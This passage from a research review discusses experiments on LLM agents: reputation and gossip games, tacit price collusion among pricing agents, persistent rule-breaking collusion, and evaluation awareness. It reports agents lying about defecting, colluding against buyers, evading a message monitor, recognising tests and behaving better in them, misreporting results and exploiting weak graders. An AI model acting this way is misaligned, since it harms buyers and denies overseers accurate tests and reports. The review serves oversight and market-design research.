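Letting donors describe their own actions reduced cooperation more. Qwen3-235B stopped cooperating altogether, and Llama 4 Maverick's cooperation rate fell from 94 to 15 percent. One of Qwen's explanations was that it could defect, claim to have cooperated and leave later partners unsure whom to believe. The reasoning version of DeepSeek continued to cooperate and always described its actions truthfully. A marketplace that publishes sellers' replies beside buyers' complaints might face the same problem, depending on which models its sellers use.

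The researchers also tested gossip in a market with six sellers, six buyers and the same payoffs as in Mailath and Samuelson's example of customised orders. With the reasoning version of DeepSeek, sellers chose high quality 11 percent of the time without reviews and 99 percent with them, and customised purchases rose from 8 to 95 percent. With o4-mini, sellers chose high quality about as often without reviews (82 percent) as with them (83 percent), but customised purchases rose from 27 to 72 percent. Reviews evidently helped those buyers trust sellers that were already behaving well. Reviews had little effect on GPT-4o mini, whose sellers chose high quality only 13 percent of the time when there were reviews.

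RepuNet, the simulated reputation system that Hu and colleagues discuss, had stable identities and no adversaries, which made cooperation easier. According to Zhu and colleagues, its designers also included altruistic agents from the start. Some of the cooperation may therefore have come from agents that would have cooperated anyway, which makes RepuNet weaker evidence that reputation can lead selfish agents to cooperate.

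### Remembering who lied last time

A reputation can also form without a registry or a rule for judging conduct. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents play 188 games of Avalon, in which a majority of "good" players try to complete missions and a secret minority of "evil" players try to sabotage them. Players argue over whom to send on each mission and then vote.

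The evidence on reputation comes mainly from 50 consecutive games among the same five agents. Each game assigned new roles at random and revealed them at the end. The agents then wrote notes on one another, which they could read in later games. They referred to past games 105 times in their discussions. For instance, one agent preferred to send two others on a first mission because that pair had played more conservatively in earlier games.

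Ellawela counted the favourable words in the agents' notes after 20 games. In the remaining games, the two most praised players, Alice and Diana, joined approved missions 150 times, about 46 percent more than the 103 times for the two least praised, Bob and Eve. The gap was 38 percent after excluding the times players chose themselves. This is only a correlation across four players, and something else about how Alice and Diana played might explain both the praise and their places on missions.

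It is also unclear whether the agents should have relied on these reputations. Because roles are random, a player who was evil in one game is no more likely to be evil in the next. Past games can show only how someone behaves in each role. The notes contain some of this information, since agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. But they wrote this after learning his role, which may have influenced their judgement. By game 35, Bob was warning that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

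A separate comparison tested memory more directly, with 60 games in which agents remembered earlier ones and 60 in which they did not. The evil players won 40 of the games with memory and 48 of those without. Memory may have helped the good players, but a gap this size could easily arise by chance.

Avalon provides little evidence about deterrence, because the rules reward evil players for sabotage and a new role removes most of the reason to fear a bad record. It does show agents exploiting trust. Evil players let early missions succeed before sabotaging later ones in 9 of 12 games with medium or high reasoning effort. At low effort, they did so in none of the 6 directly comparable games and in 27 of 76 other five-player games. These samples are small. The tactic resembles that of a seller who fills small orders honestly before stealing a large one.

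### Playing against oneself

Models may also treat a partner differently because of what it is, before it has done anything. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested this form of counterpart recognition with a 20-round public goods game. Each player receives 10 points a round and decides how many to contribute. In the two-player version, each point contributed returns 0.8 points to each player, so the contributor loses 0.2 points but the pair gains overall.

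In the first study, GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played against Qwen3-235B. The researchers told each model either that it faced "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it faced itself. They also told it to prioritise the common good or its own payoff, or gave it no instructions beyond the rules. The table covers pairs with the same instructions and shows how much their average contributions changed, in points out of 10, when the models were told they faced themselves.

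| Model | Both for the common good | Both neutral | Both selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 |

Models instructed to serve the common good became less generous when told they were playing themselves, and models instructed to be selfish became more generous. For most models, a gap of two or three points appeared in the first round, before they had seen how their partner behaved. The largest average change was 4.2 points, for a selfish Qwen playing a partner instructed to serve the common good. Long and Teplica suggest that models may expect a copy to reason as they do, but the models rarely mentioned this in their explanations.

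Much of the effect disappeared when the researchers changed the prompt in a second study. They reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the partner's name every round and no longer asked for reasoning. Most changes were smaller than 1 point. When both players were selfish, Qwen's contributions fell by 0.6 instead of rising by 2.6 as before. The repeated reminders may have caused some of the original effect. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4's output included a complaint about "the SEVENTH reminder" of the rules and its opponent.

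A third study had four real copies of a model play together. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to serve the common good, contributed up to 2.5 points more when told that the others were copies, the opposite of its response in the two-player games. Qwen, instructed to be selfish, also contributed up to 2.5 points more, while Llama with selfish instructions contributed less and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Telling a model that it is playing with copies of itself can therefore change how much it contributes, but in these results the direction depended on the model, its instructions and the wording of the prompt.

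### From games to markets

Researchers set the agents' goals in all of these experiments. They told CoopEval's models to maximise total points and told the gossiping agents exactly how much to value future payoffs. Operators may give real agents narrower goals, such as getting the lowest price on today's order. Several models that had cooperated for the sake of their reputations stopped when future payoffs counted for little (δ = 0.1), so narrow goals could undo the effect of a well-designed registry.

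The games are also short. The gossip experiments lasted 36 rounds, but only one pair met in each round, so every agent made four decisions as a donor. CoopEval's main experiments ran for 15 rounds. Gatta and colleagues' model predicts that agents are most tempted to exploit a reputation once it has become valuable, and neither set of experiments leaves much time to build one up and then exploit it.

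Names were fixed throughout, and no agent could run several accounts or pass its record to a different model. A renaming option would be easy to add to the gossip game, and varying its price would test whether models take a new name to escape a bad record when they would gain from it, and whether their partners start to treat newcomers less favorably until they build a good record.

Newer models have replaced the ones in these experiments, so the exact rates of cooperation are out of date. The differences between models may hold for longer. If newer models resemble the reasoning version of DeepSeek, they will respond to reputation more reliably than the average model in these studies, and they may also detect sooner when a reputation is no longer worth keeping.

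## How memory and recognition sustain collusion

The prospect of future business can make a seller ship good boxes, but it can also stop sellers from competing. Suppose five packaging companies make identical boxes at the same cost, and each lets an agent set its price. If the agents compete, the price falls to cost and nobody makes a profit. If they all charge what a monopolist would, they share a profit of 100 a week, or 20 each. An agent that charges slightly less than the rest can take almost the whole 100 once, but it earns nothing afterwards if the others respond by competing permanently.

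### The cartel's arithmetic

With n equal sellers and a monopoly profit of 1 a round, each member of the cartel earns 1/n. Keeping the price high is at least as profitable as undercutting when

(1/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), written for the European Commission, derives this threshold. It rises from 0.5 for two sellers to 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five, because in a larger group each seller has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by taking everyone else's. The sellers don't have to discuss this. Collusion is tacit when each keeps its price high only because it expects the others to retaliate if it cuts the price.

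The threshold for collusion between two sellers is the same as for honest trade in the weekly box purchase. Conditions that give a seller a reason to ship good boxes to a returning buyer therefore also allow two sellers to overcharge that buyer.

Undercutting is safer if the other sellers may not find out who did it. Suppose they trace a price cut to its author with probability q, and only a traced cut ends the cartel. Keeping the price high is then at least as profitable as a single cut when

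(1/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + (1 − q)δ(1/n)/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by n(1 − δ) and rearranging gives

q ≥ (n − 1)(1 − δ)/δ

At δ = 0.8, q must be at least 0.25 for two sellers, 0.5 for three and 1 for five, which means five sellers would have to trace every price cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent condition for two sellers who may fail to notice each other's price cuts.

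Honest trade among changing partners required q to be at least 0.625 at the same δ. Comparing the two thresholds cannot show whether cartels need less information, because the punishments differ. In the earlier model, a cheat's record stays bad, and each later partner separately may or may not hear of it. In the cartel model, one successful trace ends all members' cartel profits at once.

As with honest trade, these conditions show only that collusion is possible. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies which outcome learning agents reach. The agents in its model test their beliefs about one another and experiment less when they are doing well, so the agent with the lowest payoff is the most likely to disrupt an arrangement. In the long run, the group settles on the outcome in which its worst-off member does as well as possible. Letting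 agents respond to more rounds of public history never makes that outcome worse for them, apart from small errors, and can make it better. If the agents are sellers, their gain comes at the buyers' expense.

### Language models that set prices

Fish and colleagues ran an early test of whether language models collude in this way. Garra (2026) summarises and partly repeats it in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Two GPT-4 agents sold competing products for 300 rounds. Each could see the last 100 rounds and its own notes, but could not send messages. Nobody told the agents to collude, yet their prices rose above the competitive level. The researchers then returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. The agent set higher prices than it had the first time, which is direct evidence that what an agent carries over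 from earlier rounds can raise prices.

Keppo and colleagues used a similar market to find out what makes such collusion fail. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each unit cost $1 to make, and with two sellers the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price $1.92. Most agents could see up to 100 past rounds, including their rivals' prices. The researchers set each agent's patience by stating a discount factor (δ) of 0.95 or 0 in its prompt, and ran each condition ten times for up to 1,000 rounds.

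| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two impatient | $1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one running on a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% |
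| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% |

The last column makes the larger groups look more competitive than they were, because the competitive price falls as sellers join. The paper's demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Three sellers charged 46 percent more than their competitive price, four charged 23 percent more and five charged 15 percent more. The three sellers charged the full monopoly price for a group of their size. Five sellers never settled on a common price. A δ of 0.95 would be high enough for them to collude in the simple model above, so they may have had a reason to collude but no way to coordinate.

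Hiding one seller's prices from the other had a large effect. The seller that could not see prices stayed at about $1.60, and its rival undercut it slightly. Without a record of the rival's behaviour, the first seller could neither follow a price rise nor punish a cut. But when Keppo and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5-mini, hiding the prices only reduced overpricing from 57 to 42 percent.

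Combining a large language model with a Q-learning program also prevented stable collusion. A Q-learning program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation and usually picks the most profitable one. The language model tried to hold a steady price, but the program kept jumping between prices and did not respond to the model's signals. Combining a large language model with a smaller one, by contrast, hardly lowered prices, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger.

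Sellers can collude by dividing up markets as well as by fixing prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which language-model firms with persistent memory divided several products among themselves, again without communicating.

### Talk and oversight in an auction

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal in lots over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to each seller and $100 to each buyer, so the competitive price was $90. The sellers could talk to each other, and every agent could add one entry per round to a lasting memory.

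Sellers that could message one another coordinated more and asked for higher prices. Their average trade price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 for sellers that could not. Their total profit was lower, at $451 compared with $613, probably because their higher asking prices lost them some trades. The confidence intervals overlapped for both measures, so the experiment is better evidence that sellers that can communicate try to collude than that they benefit from it.

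Agrawal and colleagues then added a monitor that read the sellers' messages. They warned the sellers that collusion would cost them their trading licences, and if the monitor found clear collusion, they limited all messages to five characters. The average price fell to $86.24, though some sellers kept signalling with single characters such as a downward arrow. The monitor had almost no effect in another condition, where the chief executive of the sellers' company threatened to decommission sellers that did not keep healthy margins. The price was then $96.26 without the monitor and $96.16 with it.

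### Whether collusion depends on the partner

A platform that decides which sellers compete could disrupt collusion by repeatedly changing the pairs, which looks very effective against Q-learning programs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of these programs to set prices. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the pairs averaged 0.67. When the researchers stopped the learning and matched each program with one from another pair, the average fell to 0.13. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, had also found that collusion vanished outside the pair that learned it.

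The programs do not recognise their partners, however. Each has a table fitted to the prices its partner tends to set, and the table is of little use against anyone else. The threat of punishment does not sustain their collusion either. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, a program lowered its price both after its rival cut prices and after its rival raised them. Economists had interpreted the first response as punishment. The most profitable departure from the collusive pattern would have increased a program's profit by 17.5 percent on average, but the programs never tried it.

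Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, randomly assigned programs to keep one partner during learning or to change partners after every episode. Keeping the same partner raised profits by 27 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, averaged over training. The effect also appeared when programs could not see their rivals' prices and so could not punish them. One possible explanation is that two learners that keep meeting learn from the same run of prices, so their estimates of what high prices earn rise together. The researchers' tests only partly supported this explanation.

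The benefit of changing partners did not always last. At the end of training, the gap was 52 percent when rivals' prices were hidden but 15 percent when they were visible, and the smaller gap could be due to chance.

Evidence on language models is thinner. Arslan and colleagues also gave untrained models a record of their own past rounds and either kept pairs fixed or changed them every round. When the prompt left out rivals' prices, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model earned more with a fixed partner in all eight repetitions, by an average of 44 percent of the gap. When the prompt included those prices, the difference was 22 percent in one set of runs and 1 percent in the next. Two models from other families charged high prices whether or not their partners changed.

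### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Cartel theory holds that agents collude because they gain from it. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether language models stop colluding once that gain disappears. The agents in this experiment collude by breaking a rule together, which harms the operator who relies on the rule.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, each check a piece of Python code for bugs. They exchange evidence in messages of at most 200 characters, and each then accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received the other's complete log. A log has at least 2,000 characters and never fits, so obeying the rule means always rejecting. But the agents earn points when their verdicts match whether the work was correct, and it usually is, so they score higher by accepting.

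Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted. Once a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history and resumed it under various conditions, so that the runs being compared started from the same history. The experiment used 45 saved histories, 15 from each of three models, and 1,325 runs. The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
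|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops with notice | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained penalty for accepting | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12 | 79 | 16 |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
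| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the behaviour. But removing the reward did not reliably end the collusion, even when every episode began with a notice that the reward had stopped. A penalty of 10 points for each unverified acceptance made little difference by itself. When the penalty came with a message naming the violation, GPT-6-Luna mostly stopped colluding, while the other two models mostly continued.

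Cahyono replaced an agent by wiping its memory and leaving its partner's intact. With the reward stopped, the newcomer always rejected unverified work, so the pair never colluded. But the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73 percent of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 percent with DeepSeek and 56 percent with Gemini. The GPT-6-Luna rate was also 73 percent when the agent was told that its partner was new and remembered nothing, and the agent did not mention the change in any of its 146 explanations.

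The agents' memory therefore mattered more than their recognition of a particular partner. Unlike the Q-learning programs, the remaining agents had learned something they could use with any partner, namely that a summary is good enough. Partners still had some influence, since GPT-6-Luna and Gemini accepted less often beside a newcomer that kept rejecting than beside their old partner.

When the reward continued, newcomers also learned to collude. GPT-6-Luna pairs with one experienced agent colluded within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs for two fresh agents. For Gemini, the counts were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. Fresh DeepSeek pairs colluded so quickly that an experienced agent could not speed them up. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer came from another model family.

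Deleting only part of the memory also often failed to stop the collusion. After the reward stopped, Cahyono removed the agents' past chat, their private reflections or the reasons they had given for their verdicts. Removing the chat ended GPT-6-Luna's collusion and reduced Gemini's to 45 percent of episodes, but DeepSeek's stayed at 100 percent. Without the private reflections, all three models still colluded in most episodes.

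A small test with five GPT-6-Luna histories suggests that agents needed to remember rewarded episodes to keep colluding, and that remembering collusion without a reward was not enough. Agents that could remember only their last two episodes stopped colluding at once. Those that could remember five stopped as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, and those with a full history continued.

The agents do not seem to have become loyal to each other. In a further test with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether it had received the complete log, and told it that its partner would lose points if it said "no". All of them answered truthfully. When their partner had admitted that its work might be wrong, colluding agents accepted the work in only 2 of 27 cases.

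Cahyono removed the limit on message length so that complete logs could get through, and this worked immediately. When Cahyono then planted faulty work, colluding agents accepted it in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini, about the same as agents with no memory. Waiving a rule that nobody could follow was arguably sensible at first, and Cahyono regards only the agents' continuing to waive it as the problem.

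The experiment does not show how common such persistence is. It included only pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes, and the agents could reread their entire history, which many deployed agents cannot do. When GPT-6-Luna searched databases instead of checking code, it colluded in only 1 of 25 episodes after an announcement that the reward had stopped.

### Changing partners, hiding names and clearing memory

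All three remedies also interfere with honest trade, so it matters how likely collusion is in practice. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) considers the objection that small, stable experimental markets exaggerate the danger, especially for markets with many firms or fast-changing conditions. Keppo and colleagues' results partly support this objection, since differences between sellers usually lowered prices. To the further objection that the law often tolerates tacit collusion among people, the paper argues that this tolerance assumes such collusion is difficult and unstable, which may not be true of AI agents.

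Changing partners can break up a cartel without ending honest trade, but only under certain conditions. Suppose a buyer picks two of eight sellers at random each week and splits its order between them if they quote the same price. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, a seller can expect the equivalent of 9/4 = 2.25 more meetings with this buyer, but only 9/28 ≈ 0.32 more with this week's rival. Cheating the buyer with thin boxes earns the seller an extra 1 now but loses it 1 at each later meeting with the buyer, so honesty is more profitable. Undercutting the rival earns the seller an extra half of the monopoly profit now but loses it half at each later meeting with that rival, so undercutting is more profitable than colluding.

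This works only if the other six sellers don't learn of the price cut. If a public record shows who undercut whom, all seven rivals can retaliate, and the cartel becomes as stable as honest trade. The calculation also assumes that sellers respond to incentives. An agent that has picked up a habit, like the agents in Cahyono's experiment, may take it to each new partner, so changing partners while the reward continues could spread it. And if buyers lose their regular sellers too, honest trade has to rely on records, which sustained less cooperation in CoopEval than fixed partners did.

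Hiding names is a weak remedy for collusion. In a market with only two sellers, each always knows when the other has undercut it, and a larger cartel can respond to any low price, whoever set it. To prevent this, the market would have to hide prices as well, and Arslan and colleagues found that fixed partners raised profits even then. Hiding names would also stop buyers from avoiding a seller that ships thin boxes, and make it harder for investigators to trace an overcharge to the responsible company.

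**Clearing memory** had the strongest effect in Cahyono's main experiment, but it needs to be complete and frequent. Suppose a market wipes every agent's memory with probability w each week, and the agents then resume cooperating or colluding. Punishments last only until the next wipe, so δ(1 − w) replaces δ in the conditions for both honest trade and cartels. If δ is 0.98 and w is 1/4, δ(1 − w) is 0.735, which is too low to sustain a cartel of four or five sellers but high enough to sustain a cartel of two or three, as well as honest trade between a buyer and a seller. Breaking up a two-seller cartel would take a wipe about every other week, which would also end honest trade.

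Agents may not start colluding again after their memories are wiped, and Cahyono's did not without a reward. But they can pick up the old pattern from their surroundings. When Cahyono wiped the sellers' memories in a small auction test, the sellers read the public record of trades and kept charging the same price.

Who controls the memory also matters. In the code-checking experiment, the operator whose rule the agents broke could wipe both agents' memories. The packaging companies profit from their agents' high prices and have no reason to wipe their memories, so a marketplace or regulator would have to require it. Wiping would also destroy evidence of the collusion unless someone copied the records first.

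Other remedies do not change the agents' memory. Garra tested three of these on DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from profits brought prices close to that level. Adding a third seller that set prices at random pushed them below the level expected in a market with such a seller. Warnings may work better on some models. When Keppo and colleagues told patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, the average price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above cost. But firms that benefit from high prices have little reason to add such an instruction, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether they had.

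## How recognising a test undermines evaluation

A regulator can test a selling agent by placing an order and measuring the cardboard that arrives, much as retailers send mystery shoppers to check on their staff. But an agent that recognises the staged order can fill it properly and go on cheating everyone else.

Suppose an agent ships good boxes when it believes an order is a test and thin ones when it believes the order is real. If it recognises each test with probability h, independently of the others, it passes n tests in a row with probability hⁿ. At h = 0.8, it passes ten in a row about 11 percent of the time. The table also shows how much a buyer learns from ten clean tests if they start out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the seller is this kind of agent and otherwise assume it is honest.

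| Share of tests recognised (h) | Chance of passing ten tests | Buyer's suspicion after ten passes | Tests needed for a 95% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 1.2% | 14 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 6.2% | 59 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 9.1% | 299 |
| 1 | 100% | 10% | No number is enough |

As h approaches 1, a clean record, like one built on small jobs, shows the buyer only how the agent behaves when cheating isn't worthwhile.

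Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the agent cheats whenever it thinks it can. If it cheated on only one in ten of the orders it believed were real, it would pass ten tests 82 percent of the time at h = 0.8. Recognition is also unlikely to be independent from one test to the next. If a regulator writes all its staged orders from one template, an agent with an 80 percent chance of recognising the template has an 80 percent chance of passing every test, whether there are ten or a hundred. A few tests of different kinds can therefore reveal more than many of the same kind.

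An agent may also mistake real orders for tests. If it does so in a share f of them, it cheats in 1 − f of real orders and 1 − h of tests, so cheating is

(1 − f)/(1 − h)

times as common in real use as in tests. With h = 0.8 and f = 0.1, this ratio is 4.5. If h and f are equal, the agent cannot tell the two apart, and tests measure its real conduct accurately even if it suspects a test half the time.

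### Tests as a deterrent

Tests that an agent cannot recognise can also prevent misconduct, provided that failing one is costly. Suppose the manufacturer in the weekly box purchase measures the cardboard only when it has staged an order as a test, and never notices thin boxes otherwise. By cheating, the seller gains 1 if the order is real. If the order is a test, it gains nothing and loses the buyer's trust for good. At δ = 0.98 that loss is worth 49, because from the next week onward the seller would earn 49 instead of 98. If a share t of orders are tests, honesty is at least as profitable when

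49t ≥ 1 − t

or when t is at least 1/50. About one staged order a year is enough to keep the seller honest in every other week too.

A seller that recognises some tests can behave well in those and cheat in the rest, where a test is less likely. The condition for deterring it then becomes

49t(1 − h) ≥ (1 − t)(1 − f)

With h = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the manufacturer would have to make about one order in twelve a test. If the seller recognises every test, no number of tests will deter it.

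Ivanov, who designed a set of tests called LURE to be hard to recognise, argues that it is not a serious problem if models always suspect a test, even during real use, as long as they can't tell the two apart. This is right for an agent that behaves better when it suspects a test. But some models may behave worse, because they think that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Such an agent could cheat a real customer, believing that the customer does not exist.

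### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use when asked to. The benchmark contains 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, including chats and coding sessions. A model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions about it, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have harmed anyone and whether the requester already seems to know what a good response would look like. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test.

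Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, using a fifth of the transcripts to find the set that worked best. Questions that suit one model can do little better than guessing on another. Even for a single model, the answer can depend on the question, because a task can look useful and still look as though it came from a test suite. When they asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind certain coding and office tasks, it almost never identified them as tests, but it nearly always did when they asked where the tasks came from.

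They report the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real episode, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. The four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

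AUROC does not determine h, because an agent can recognise more tests by accepting more false alarms. For a rough conversion, suppose the scores for tests and for real episodes follow bell curves of equal width, and the agent mistakes 10 percent of real episodes for tests. It would then recognise about 39 percent of tests at an AUROC of 0.76 and 67 percent at 0.89. By the ratio above, cheating would be about 1.5 times as common in real use as in tests at the lower AUROC, and 2.8 times as common at the higher.

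Recognition may be easier when models act as agents. Needham and colleagues (2025), whose benchmark Li and colleagues built on, found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks. Under the same assumptions, a score of 0.95 means that an agent recognises about 85 percent of tests.

### Writing style and exam format

A model can score well on such a benchmark for reasons that have little to do with tests. Li and colleagues asked six models to judge how much transcripts from the same six models looked like real use. Every judge, whichever company had made it, rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25 percent of the variation in scores, but it should have explained none, because all the transcripts came from real use.

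Replacing the end of each conversation with the judge's own writing did not solve the problem, even when the researchers replaced the last nine messages, so they adjusted the scores. For each combination of model family and conversation type, they rescaled the scores to match how the judge rates transcripts from its own family. They then moved each original score only a tenth of the way towards the rescaled one because some groups were small.

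In a check on six models, the adjustment brought the results closer to those from own-family transcripts alone. The own-family results are a better guide to a deployed agent because it mostly sees its own writing, both in tests and in real use. The range from 0.76 to 0.89 was calculated without the adjustment.

Other models react to the format of an exam question. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The best at recognising tests in chat transcripts, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, while people reached 0.819 in Needham and colleagues' study. Training models to follow instructions raised their scores by 0.05 to 0.17, while making them ten times as large added only about 0.07.

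Nayan and colleagues then used prompts in which some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual messages. The best score fell to 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 0.644 to 0.491, no better than guessing. It labelled nearly everything in benchmark format as a test, including real requests. A regulator could fool such a model by writing staged orders the way customers write them, though this may not work on stronger models, which can use many other cues.

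EvalDetectBench probably overstates how often models recognise a test without being asked. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit, since a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The limit holds only if models do not hide this ability by deliberately answering wrongly, and nobody has tested whether they do. The real-use transcripts also come from public sources, which may differ from the private traffic that most agents handle.

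### Recognition that models do not mention

Testers often look for signs that a model recognises a test in what it writes, particularly its step-by-step reasoning. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared this with the internal activity of six open models. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. Using this difference to sort other prompts into tests and real conversations gave an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in each model.

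The models rarely mentioned being tested. Another model checked 3,000 of each model's responses to test questions and found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 percent of them. The internal signal also did not predict which responses would mention a test. But when Heidari and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal in four of the models, those models mentioned tests more often. The signal can evidently affect what a model writes, but a tester who reads only the text will usually miss it.

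Removing remarks about being tested from the training data may not stop models from making them. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers first discarded every training example that showed awareness of being tested. The models still expressed this awareness more often as training went on.

Anthropic checks whether its models recognise tests without saying so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model and its safety tests. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made.

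Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of its transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. A model can recognise a test without that affecting its choice, so the 43 percent is not an estimate of h. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for giving almost no indication of whether recognition made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell how far to discount the model's good results.

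Some evaluators have become reluctant to draw conclusions. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the evaluation organisation METR named evaluation awareness as its main concern about Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

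### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test is harmless if the agent behaves the same way regardless. Anthropic trains Claude to follow instructions to do this. The model can point out that it may be in a test, but it should act as if the consequences may be real.

A short experiment suggests that Claude Fable 5.2 cheats less when told that it is being tested. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), the model worked on a honeypot, a task designed to tempt it into taking a forbidden shortcut. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line reduced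 cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 percent.

If the line only told the model that it was in a test, a tester who included the line would underestimate cheating in the unlabelled version by a factor of almost five. The unlabelled figure could also be too low if Fable 5.2 sometimes recognised the honeypot without being told.

The model's wider record supports this. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs across peralice's whole benchmark, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. At first, peralice thought some of those cases were grading errors because the model's explanations seemed so honest. On closer reading, peralice found that the model had misreported numbers in its solutions. It also exploited a flawed grader in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a honeypot. Peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 overclaims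 and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. A buyer comparing their benchmark scores would have expected a much larger difference.

The evidence is limited. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it "very tentative". The added line had seemed the most revealing one in earlier work, and it is a much more obvious clue than most tests contain. After a reader's comment, peralice withdrew the original title, which had called the model very paranoid.

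The line about measuring behaviour might also have caused the drop by reminding the model to behave well, whether or not it distinguishes tests from real use. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, with various descriptions of the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the original requests and 13.2 percent when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response. Compliance was even lower, at 12.2 percent, when the prompt described the situation as real. Both descriptions may have suggested that the answer mattered. peralice's experiment would be more informative with a third version of the prompt, which told Fable 5.2 that a customer was going to use its work.

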